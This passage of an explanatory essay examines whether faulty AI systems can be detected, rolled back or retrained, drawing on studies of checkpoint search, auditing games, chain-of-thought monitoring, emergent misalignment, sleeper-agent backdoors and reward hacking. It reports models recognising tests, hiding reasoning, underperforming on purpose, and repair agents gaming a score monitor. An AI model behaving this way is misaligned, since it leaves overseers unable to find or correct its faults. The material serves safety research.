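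Similarly, a government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits needs its citizens' work and income less, and so has less reason to give them a say. Culture has had a safeguard because ideas need living people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with their communities. An ideology that AI systems pass among themselves could do far more damage and still survive.

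Competition pushes people along this path. AI systems can work around the clock and are easy to copy, and companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. The race between AI developers is a special case of this. Early warnings may also be misleading. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise during the first part of the transition and collapse before automation is complete. Workers would then be earning more than ever in the years when it would be easiest to change course.

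A hospital that has replaced its planners with software can reverse that step by hiring new ones, but only while people still train for the job. Once everyone expects software to do the planning, young people stop training for it and employers stop paying for the training, an effect that Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. After some years, the hospital has no trained planners to hire.

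The government could then pay to train planners and require hospitals to employ them. But by then it may draw much of its revenue from AI companies, which can spend some of their profits on lobbying against the rule. Voters could insist on the rule anyway, but they may be getting much of their news and advice from AI systems, and a government that no longer needs their labour risks less by ignoring them. So the remedy for each step relies on an institution that another step has weakened. If a country acts early, it can undo one change using institutions that still work, rather than having to repair several institutions at once later.

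Rollback is almost irrelevant to this process. Every AI scheduler in the country may do exactly what its owner wants, so developers have no fault to train away. Going back from March's version to February's would still leave the same planners out of work, because the older version is about as cheap. This is why the paper argues that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions won't be sufficient.

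### Could owners and voters still steer?

One objection that Kulveit and colleagues anticipate is that new technology has usually made people better off. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through electrification and computers. They reply that earlier inventions took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum is worth doing, and AI is increasingly able to do both. If they are right, the historical record offers little reassurance, but it can't support their case either, which rests entirely on the mechanism they propose.

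The other objection is that people would notice the change and stop it. The reply is that growth and apparent prosperity could hide it, and that the companies gaining from it would use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

A harder objection to this case starts from one of its assumptions, that AI systems may do as they are told. The law protects the people who own these systems, but voters make the law and can tax the owners. Pensioners already live this way. They do no paid work, and governments take great care not to anger them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes, thought that government coercion, including taxes, could support people "in high style" on the output of robots, perhaps for a long time, though he expected robots to succeed humanity eventually.

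Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might remain rich through share ownership, redistribution or a basic income, but argue that their influence over the economy could still shrink towards nothing. AI labour would be too fast and complex for people to oversee, and some AI systems might in effect own themselves. A government that had little need of its citizens would also have little incentive to keep representing them.

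The last point explains how a government could ignore its voters without losing revenue, but not why it would succeed. An obedient AI adviser might help voters follow the national budget, which hardly any of them can do now. Countries that live on oil are a partial test, since they too can fund themselves without taxing wages. Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place first. But both countries still need human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order. AI could remove that check as well, and the oil countries provide no evidence of what would happen then.

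It also matters which people the systems obey. Kaczynski allows that humans might keep control of the machines, but predicts that a tiny elite would then have no further use for everyone else. Owners may well be able to direct obedient systems, but that doesn't help a nurse who owns no shares unless her vote still counts.

### The comparison with electricity

Much of the sceptics' case would apply equally well to electricity. No modern hospital can do without it for long, a country that gave it up would fall behind its neighbours, and switching it off everywhere would kill a great many people. Yet hardly anyone concludes that electricity controls us. The one serious reply to the treatise in *Erewhon* argues similarly that a machine is only an extra limb, and that people are no more enslaved to their machines than to their own legs.

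People also keep correcting the electricity supply while depending on it completely. They regulate its price and change how they generate it. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 without losing its supply. People can depend on a whole system and still replace any of its parts, which is probably the best answer to Butler and Kaczynski. They are right that withdrawal becomes harder over time, but this is true of any successful infrastructure and doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost control.

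AI differs from electricity because it can take over some of the judgement people need to correct it. Everyone in a hospital notices a power cut at once, and engineers diagnose the fault themselves. But an AI scheduler can go wrong without anyone noticing. The manager who reviews it may use another AI system to summarise its performance, and the official who regulates it may use a third to draft the rules. AI might also replace voters, soldiers and clerks as people whose cooperation a government needs, which electricity never did. Kulveit and colleagues rely on these premises specific to AI far more than Butler does.

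Some of the premises also become more plausible as AI becomes more capable. Kaczynski's argument assumes decisions too complicated for people to make, and Wiener's assumes machines that act too fast for the people watching them to keep up. The gradual disempowerment argument depends less on capability. An AI scheduler can replace a planner even if it is slightly worse, provided it is much cheaper, so AI could keep replacing human labour for years even if it stopped improving.

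The gap in ability also matters for rollback. A hospital that returns to an old model gets the old model's abilities, but it has since planned its wards, staffing and budgets around a better one. Electricity is a poor comparison here, because current from a sixty-year-old power station runs an operating theatre as well as current from a new one.

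## Whether the fault can be found

Every remedy so far assumes that somebody knows about the fault. Sceptics can add that people can't correct what they don't understand. But the hospital might know three separate things about its scheduler: that something is wrong, when it began, and why. Ward staff can notice that certain patients keep slipping down the queue, and they may be able to date the change to March by going through old schedules. To explain it, the supplier would have to trace it to particular training data, a reward signal or a line of code.

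To roll back a model, developers only need to notice the fault and work out when it began, as the GPT-4o case showed. To retrain it, they also need some explanation of the fault, because they have to choose new examples or rewards, and a wrong guess about the cause may leave the fault in place. The explanation can be shallow. For example, it may be enough to know that the training data included old schedules in which clerks had pushed unreliable patients to the back, even if nobody can say which weights encode that pattern.

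The optimists are right that people can correct a system without understanding it, but somebody has to know of a version that was sound, and one may not exist. Even if the fault did begin in March, the lack of complaints in February is weak evidence that the February version was sound, because the staff may not have been looking for faults.

### Searching 1,000 checkpoints

Suppose the supplier has kept 1,000 checkpoints in date order. The oldest is sound, the newest is faulty, and the fault persists once it appears. The supplier tests the middle checkpoint. If it is faulty, the fault began there or earlier, and if it is sound, the fault began later. Each test halves the number of checkpoints left to search, so about ten tests are enough to find the last sound version.

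If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The supplier can raise this by running each test three times and taking the majority answer. The majority is right if all three runs are right (probability 0.729) or exactly two are (0.243), which gives a total of 0.972. The chance that all ten majority answers are right is then about 75%, and the search takes 30 runs. With five runs of each test, the chance is about 92%.

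Missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm about a sound checkpoint sends the search too far back, so the supplier restores a version that is older than necessary but works. A missed fault sends the search to later checkpoints, which are all faulty, so the supplier restores a faulty version. If in doubt, the supplier should restore an older version than the one the search identifies.

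Repeating the test helps only if its errors are independent. Suppose the fault appears only with patients who have missed an appointment, and the test consists of 200 imaginary patients who never have. Every checkpoint passes, however many times the supplier runs the test, and the search ends at the version just before the newest, which is almost certainly faulty too. A fault that grows gradually causes a different problem, because it doesn't begin at any single checkpoint.

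### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three bugs made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The bugs were in the software that ran the models, not in the weights, so engineers could at least read the faulty code.

| Bug | Began | Effect | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix on 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
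| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | The model sometimes lost the most probable next word | Rollback on 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the routing bug had been running for about three weeks. The fix came thirty days after the bug began.

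The date on which complaints jumped was a misleading guide to when the error began. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it shared work among its servers, which happened to send many more requests to the wrong ones. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected rose from 0.8% at first to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The engineers didn't immediately connect the complaints with the change. If they had, and had simply undone it, they would have removed most of the harm but left in place an error that was already 24 days old. It would have returned to a level at which users' reports had been too weak a signal to act on.

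The bugs were hard to find for several reasons. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had also been masking the deepest bug, which was in the word-selection code. Engineers exposed that bug the following August when they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

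Anthropic diagnosed the problems in stages. On 9 September it listed two of them as resolved, in a notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3, according to the incident log *Model output quality* (2025).

Even so, the episode supports the optimists on one point. Anthropic suspected that the word-selection bug had also affected Sonnet 4, and it rolled back the change there even though a long investigation had failed to reproduce the bug. It could act without proof because it had a suspected cause and an earlier state to return to. It did not have that option in the first three weeks of August, when it had only scattered complaints.

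### Looking for planted faults

Researchers can measure how well people find faults by planting some. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game", in which one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Other teams then had to find the objective by questioning the model, looking at its internal workings or searching its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports that several teams succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to that data failed.

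Like the team that failed, a hospital usually has no access to its supplier's training data. But it has thousands of real schedules to examine, which the players of the game did not have.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a larger, repeatable test with an AI system as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model published by Meta. Some copies flattered the user. Others quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passed off fake solutions to impossible programming problems as real ones. They planted each behaviour in four copies, one for each combination of two planting methods and two methods of training the model to resist confessing, for a total of 56 models. The investigator, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour.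 A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the target had acquired the fault. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from examples and then received training that penalised confessions. For these models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

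More evidence didn't always help. In one case, a tool for reading the model's internal processing picked out features related to the format of programming problems, a strong clue to the fake solutions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed it. In another, summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy, while thinking of the right one is hard. The hospital has the same difficulty. Once someone suspects that missed appointments matter, they can check the records in an afternoon, but they first have to think of that possibility among countless others.

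These figures could be too pessimistic, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026 and a stronger investigator would probably do better. But the investigator knew that each model had a planted fault, whereas a hospital doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so the figures could also be too optimistic. The paper acknowledges that narrow training of this kind may also leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops by accident.

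Old checkpoints can help explain what changed in a model, as well as restore it. In 2025 work cited by *AuditBench*, Julian Minder and colleagues had an AI system compare a model's internal activity before and after extra training. That system inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than systems that could only question the model.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The checkpoint search then fails in the same way as with the 200 imaginary patients, because each version that recognises the test passes every time. If later checkpoints are better at recognising tests, the supplier may conclude that the fault has disappeared when it has only become harder to detect.

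OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's leading model, treats this as a current problem. OpenAI tracks what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it instead of only doing the task. A narrower category covers cases where acting on that reasoning undermines the meaning of the test result. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to the card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside evidence that Astra can recognise evaluations.

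Testing is still useful. A hospital can run the scheduler on last month's real patients, and it would be hard for any system to distinguish those from this month's. Tests of rare and dangerous situations are more doubtful, because developers have to invent the situations, which may look artificial.

### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI measures metagaming in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write before answering and that developers can read. Reading it is the closest equivalent to asking a person why they made a decision, and there is less time to prepare a justification. A chain of thought can both reveal a fault and partly explain it, which makes it unusually valuable for retraining.

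On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. One set of tests measured how often a model followed an arbitrary instruction about its reasoning, such as to write it all in lower case. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI prefers low scores because a model that can't follow harmless instructions like these probably can't disguise its reasoning either.

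The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar change in its own tests, with 93% compliance for Astra and 48% for Sol. It also found that Astra could do much harder mathematics without writing down any reasoning. The institute had little time, and some of the mathematics problems may have been in Astra's training data. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

When OpenAI did not ask the model to hide anything, most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and the gap with Sol mostly closed where the reasoning was long. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, monitors that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly all of it in most tests. They did much worse when OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably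 catch Astra doing so covertly. A deliberately poor answer looks much like an honest failure. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects its limits better than Sol did, and gives this as the reason for releasing the model.

OpenAI had noticed the change and knew that it came with the move from one model to the next, but had not fully explained it. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the release, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in the model's architecture or to training aimed at its reasoning. The commentary argues that the decline is too large to fit the earlier trend and that something else must have contributed. One possible cause is a design that lets a model do more processing internally before it writes anything. OpenAI says that Astra uses a little of this, with minimal effect so far. According to Fortune's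 *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

The cause matters little for a rollback, since OpenAI could have kept Sol in service and withheld Astra either way, but it matters a great deal for the next model. OpenAI says in the system card, as quoted in the commentary, that it is trying to understand the increase in control to see whether it can reverse it in future training. If the critics are right, a change of design might restore much of what was lost. If greater intelligence is the whole cause, developers may have to find other ways of monitoring.

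### When retraining makes things worse

An operator often has to act before fully diagnosing the fault. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for doing this with models that make a steady stream of predictions and lose accuracy as the world changes, a problem known as concept drift. For example, a scheduling model that predicts how long surgeries take would become less accurate when surgeons adopted a new technique.

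Their procedure allows retraining only when three conditions hold:

- A statistical detector has signalled a change.
- The correct answers are known for enough recent cases, by default 70% of those in the training window.
- The model's accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

If the detector signals a change but either of the other conditions fails, the procedure alerts a person and leaves the model in service. It also alerts a person if the detector signals no change but accuracy drops or the inputs look doubtful.

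A retrained model then goes through a two-stage trial, handling a fifth of the cases at first and then all of them, with the old model in reserve. The operator restores the old model if the new one does worse by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupt.

After a rollback for corrupt data, the procedure forbids retraining, with no exceptions, until the inputs have been clean for 200 cases in a row or a long time limit runs out. After a rollback for poor performance, it permits an emergency retraining if accuracy collapses and the inputs are clean. The rules differ because corrupt data can make predictions worse even when nothing about the surgery has changed. Suppose a software update at the hospital makes the records system send every patient's age as zero. The scheduler's predictions get worse, and a detector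 that measures only the error rate can't distinguish this from the effect of a new surgical technique. But old patients still take longer to operate on than young ones. A model retrained on these records would learn that age is irrelevant and would keep ignoring it after the feed was repaired. The trial couldn't be relied on to catch the mistake, because accuracy on corrupt inputs is a poor guide to accuracy on good ones.

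The reasoning is sound, but the experiments give it only mixed support. Sadeghian and colleagues compared the procedure with six alternatives on 13 streams of data, on subjects such as electricity, flights and weather, and it did not do best overall. When they weighted one retraining the same as one wrong prediction, policies that retrained frequently did best. On four streams the procedure beat three simple alternatives at once, but only within a range of heavier weights. That range started at about 40 to 240 wrong predictions per retraining, depending on the stream, and above it never retraining was better.

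Its check on the inputs caught 99.9% of blatant corruption but only 0.5% of a subtle kind that the researchers had designed to get past it. They expected the trial stage to limit the damage from the subtle kind. Rollbacks followed the corruption in 22 of 30 runs, but the procedure did worse in every run than retraining whenever the detector signalled a change. The researchers attributed such losses partly to their own rules, which left new models with less data to learn from. The corruption in that stream also never ended, which removed the main harm the ban is meant to prevent, that of a model that has learned from bad inputs having to face good ones again.

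These models were all small classifiers, and a large language model might behave differently. Still, the input check has the same weakness as the checkpoint search, because the ban on retraining takes effect only once someone or something has recognised the corruption.

### When AI systems do the diagnosing

AI systems already do much of this work. *AuditBench* tested 13 sets of tools 16 times each on 56 models, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations, too many for any group of human auditors to carry out. People also can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor in many of the tests of Astra. An older model is appealing as a monitor because people have had longer to find its faults, but it may miss some of what a more capable model does.

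An AI auditor can also share the fault it is meant to detect. If the scheduler and the auditor both learned from hospital records in which clerks penalised missed appointments, the auditor may not flag the resulting queue as abnormal. An auditor from a different supplier helps only if its training differed in the relevant way, and the hospital can't easily find that out. A hospital that relies on an auditor must also detect the auditor's own faults and work out when they began, even if people still carry out the repairs.

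People can still check some of what an auditor reports. If it claims that March's version pushes certain patients back and February's does not, a ward manager can run both versions on the same list and compare the queues. She doesn't need to understand machine learning, and the result is enough to decide on a rollback. If the auditor reports that it found nothing, she has no specific claim to test this way. The supplier can estimate how reliable such a report is by planting faults in copies of the scheduler and counting how many the auditor finds, but it can only plant faults that somebody has already thought of.

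## Whether retraining removes the fault

Suppose the ward staff have convinced the supplier that its scheduler moves patients down the queue if they once missed an appointment. The supplier writes 5,000 example schedules that treat these patients fairly and trains the model on them. By the evening, training has adjusted the model's weights so that it reproduces the examples almost perfectly.

But the training program has scored the model on only those 5,000 schedules, and many different settings of the weights would do equally well on them. With one setting, the model no longer links missed appointments to low priority, while with another it keeps the link but overrides it in schedules that resemble the examples, which might all be for planned surgery on weekdays. Both settings get the same score, so scoring can't favour the first. Training also starts from weights that contain the link,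 and a small change that corrects the examples may leave most of it in place. The supplier can't simply delete the link, because the same weights also help the model use past missed appointments to predict who will miss the next one, which the hospital wants it to do.

Tests after retraining can miss the same cases. If the fault survives in one schedule in 250, a test of 100 schedules has a 67% chance of missing it, and a test of 1,000 has about a 2% chance. A big enough test is therefore very likely to catch a rare fault, if it uses the same mix of cases as the hospital's real work.

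### Reversing a broad fault with 120 examples

Much of the evidence comes from a fault that researchers can produce at will. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

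In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the fault and then reversed it with very little data. After they trained the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on accurate health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, with 0.5% of answers still misaligned.

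The researchers' explanation for why so little data was enough is that a model learns in pre-training to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones. Training on insecure code strengthens a malicious character, because imitating a malicious programmer helps the model predict malicious code, and that character's other habits become stronger too. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that fit this account and was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to an ordinary GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made those answers rarer. If one pattern controls most of the behaviour, a little training in the other direction can weaken it.

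This is good evidence for the optimists, and nothing like it is possible with a corrupt steward. But the model Wang and colleagues retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one they retrained on secure code. They suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly stops the fault from spreading, while training on the original subject does more to undo it. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps of training. They also warn that the result applies only to this type of misalignment. The researchers had caused the fault themselves, so they knew what to train against.

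### Faults that come back with a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether benign training removes this fault or hides it. They trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When they also told it to write its answers as strings in Python, the language of the insecure examples, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction. GPT-4o without any of this training gave none.

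The tendency remained, but at a low rate of 0.41%. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained GPT-4o once, on a mixture of insecure code and benign conversation. Mixtures with up to 90% insecure code produced at most 0.4% misaligned answers on the ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, however, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. Benign training after the bad examples therefore seems to have removed most of the fault, whereas diluting the bad examples mostly confined it to certain contexts.

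Real training data are more likely to mix faulty examples with sound ones. In a scheduler's training records, for example, clerks at a few clinics may have penalised patients for missed appointments, and those clinics may have used their own forms and abbreviations. A model trained on all the records could learn to schedule unfairly only when it sees those forms. Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar effect by training GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison and the rest were normal. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

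Researchers had already seen planted faults of this kind survive correction. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the triggered behaviour could persist through further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. Because the researchers planted the fault deliberately, the experiment provides little evidence about how often such faults arise by accident.

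A small study suggests that the main obstacle to removing a fault by retraining is getting the model to exhibit it. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) had models review their own answers for ethical problems, then trained them away from the answers that failed. This restored good behaviour from every checkpoint of a misaligned 4-billion-parameter model, however far the bad training had gone. The method had no effect on a sleeper agent made by other researchers while the bad behaviour was dormant, because there were no bad answers to train against. It corrected the behaviour once the trigger had activated it. Kolář calls for further experiments to find the method's limits.

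The most realistic case is a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which nobody had planted the fault directly. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, and it learned reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the model's misconduct then spread to sabotage and to pretending to share its developer's aims. The same account mentions a 2026 reproduction with open-weight models, in which even reward signals that looked harmless caused misalignment.

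MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, using chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. A company that tested only conversation would have concluded that the retraining had worked.

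Preventing the misalignment worked better than trying to remove it afterwards. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to hack as a form of disobedience. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculating instruction can later trigger misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. When they repeated the instruction later, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure was 11.6% when the model had generated the training answers itself. Their experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so the problem may be smaller in Anthropic's setting.

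The hospital's supplier should test the retrained scheduler on material that resembles the bad examples. To do that, it needs some idea of which examples were bad, and searching for a fault doesn't always reveal this.

### Ten faults and an automated repairer

The broadest evidence that retraining works comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did the repairs. They tried to fix ten common faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts, leaks of private information and reward hacking, in small models of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the results. They could not train a model to imitate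 a stronger one, so most of the methods relied on the faulty model's own answers.

Chen and colleagues took care to rule out narrow repairs. They scored each method on three to five tests of the same fault. For each test they calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest in 60% of cases and retraining raised this to 70%, it achieved 10 of the 40 percentage points of possible improvement, a share of one quarter. The researchers combined the shares from each test by multiplying them and taking a root (the geometric mean), so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model's result on even one test. They also kept one test secret from the agents and disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

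The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the result on the secret test. The methods generally still worked in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents could see only one test, the repair didn't generalise. This fits the scheduler example, since a model has fewer ways to pass several dissimilar tests while keeping the tendency.

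The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and on average the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison was unfair because the agents could learn from their results, while the people had to submit an idea without trying it.

The word "mitigate" in the paper's title is accurate, because the full system left most of the fault in place. In two sets of runs on flattery, it achieved 23.3% and 29.4% of the possible improvement. A hospital might welcome a scheduler that treats patients unfairly a quarter less often, but would still consider it faulty.

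In a further experiment, closer to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its safety training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint to 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. This is an early, small-scale version of what Belrose and Pope hoped for, with one generation of models helping to correct the next.

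Treating the faults together mattered because fixing one can worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined a method that trains a model to behave the same way when developers vary its inputs. The method reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased flattery. According to the paper, this happened because the method strengthens whatever the model already does reliably. In the Opus experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected any data that made one of the ten faults significantly worse, but this check did not cover other faults.

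They also did not test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where the misconduct MacDiarmid reported began. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest agents could produce convincing safety research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much of the work has no clear test of success. Chen and colleagues chose faults that do have tests, so their result is strong for faults that are already defined and measurable but provides little evidence about others.

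### Starting again from before the fault

Retraining can also start from an earlier checkpoint. If the scheduler's fault began in March, the supplier can take February's weights, correct whatever went wrong in March and repeat the month's training. February's weights never contained the fault, so the supplier doesn't have to work out whether it is gone or only suppressed. The drawbacks are the repeated training and the loss of anything useful the model learned in March that the supplier can't reproduce.

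Developers usually correct a model by changing weights that many behaviours share. In *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, Konduru (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that no general procedure can then recover the original behaviour from the altered weights alone, since different weight settings can produce similar but not identical behaviour. Restoring the original behaviour reliably therefore requires a saved copy of the model.

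To measure how well a change can be undone, he compares the probabilities that different versions of a model give to possible outputs. He uses a standard measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two versions give identical probabilities. The "recoverability factor" is:

RF = 1 − D(original, restored) / D(original, altered)

Konduru measured restoration with a factor that equals 1 if the restored model behaves exactly like the original and 0 if restoration achieved nothing. He tested two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. When he altered the shared weights directly and kept no copy, the factor was 0 at every strength of change. When he put the new behaviour in a separate set of weights and left the originals alone, the factor was 1, because removing that set returned the model to its starting behaviour within the limits of numerical precision.

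The contrast between the results follows almost directly from the set-up, because one model got its original weights back and the other didn't. Developers also routinely keep checkpoints, so they are seldom in the position Konduru describes. Still, his argument shows why further training shouldn't count as restoring the earlier model, even when it makes the visible fault disappear.

His proposal for detachable behaviours could help a supplier undo one change and keep others. Suppose the supplier had added three separate modules to the scheduler since February, for theatre lists, beds and nurses' shifts. It could remove a faulty bed module and keep the other two, whereas restoring February's checkpoint would remove all three. This works only if the fault is in the module, and the remaining modules may need further training if they had adapted to the one removed.

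Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide better evidence on how much a developer gives up by returning to an earlier checkpoint. They trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, saving checkpoints during training. Only two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, developed emergent misalignment in both of two runs, and three others did so in one. For each of these seven runs, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the model did not behave measurably worse than the version trained on secure code.

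The models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. They had 93% of the skill on average at the last acceptable checkpoint. DeepSeek reached that checkpoint after 8 of 40 training steps, with 93% of the skill in one run and all of it in the other. The lowest figure was 75%, in one run of Qwen3-235B. So a developer who saves checkpoints frequently can sometimes return to a version from before the fault and lose very little of the skill. Developers who fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI can't access the intermediate checkpoints, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that training in much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

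Here the model learned the skill and the fault from the same examples, but at different times. The two may be harder to separate when they are more closely related. In a second experiment, on medical advice, the researchers looked for a checkpoint that had learned the task without becoming less truthful in general, and found one in only 67% of cases. For the scheduler, predicting who will miss an appointment and pushing those people back may be even more closely related.

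### When the fault is older than the checkpoint

A checkpoint that passes every test may already contain the conditions for the fault. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B appeared well behaved under ordinary prompts but did about as badly as the fully trained model under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. DeepSeek's early checkpoint withstood those prompts about as well as its secure-code counterpart. An operator who restored the Qwen checkpoint would not have gone back far enough to remove the fault.

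Some of the fault's causes date from pre-training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment to documents in a sample of a million web pages from an open pre-training collection. The closest matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful machines or people. Strengthening individual patterns in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening them returned misaligned models almost to normal.

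A base model trained on stories about villains can imitate them, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. This ability becomes a fault only when later training makes it a habit. But every checkpoint after pre-training has this ability, so the same mistake in post-training can make the model behave like a villain again. Removing the stories would require a new pre-training run, and a model trained without them might be worse at recognising villains.

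Deliberate tampering is a more serious version of the problem. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a hidden fault planted during pre-training survived clean post-training. If that happened to a commercial model, every product built on the same base could inherit the fault, and rolling back to the previous year's version might not help. If retraining and rollback both failed, the hospital would have to switch to a model with a different base, which might solve the problem.

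### When the same data and rewards bring it back

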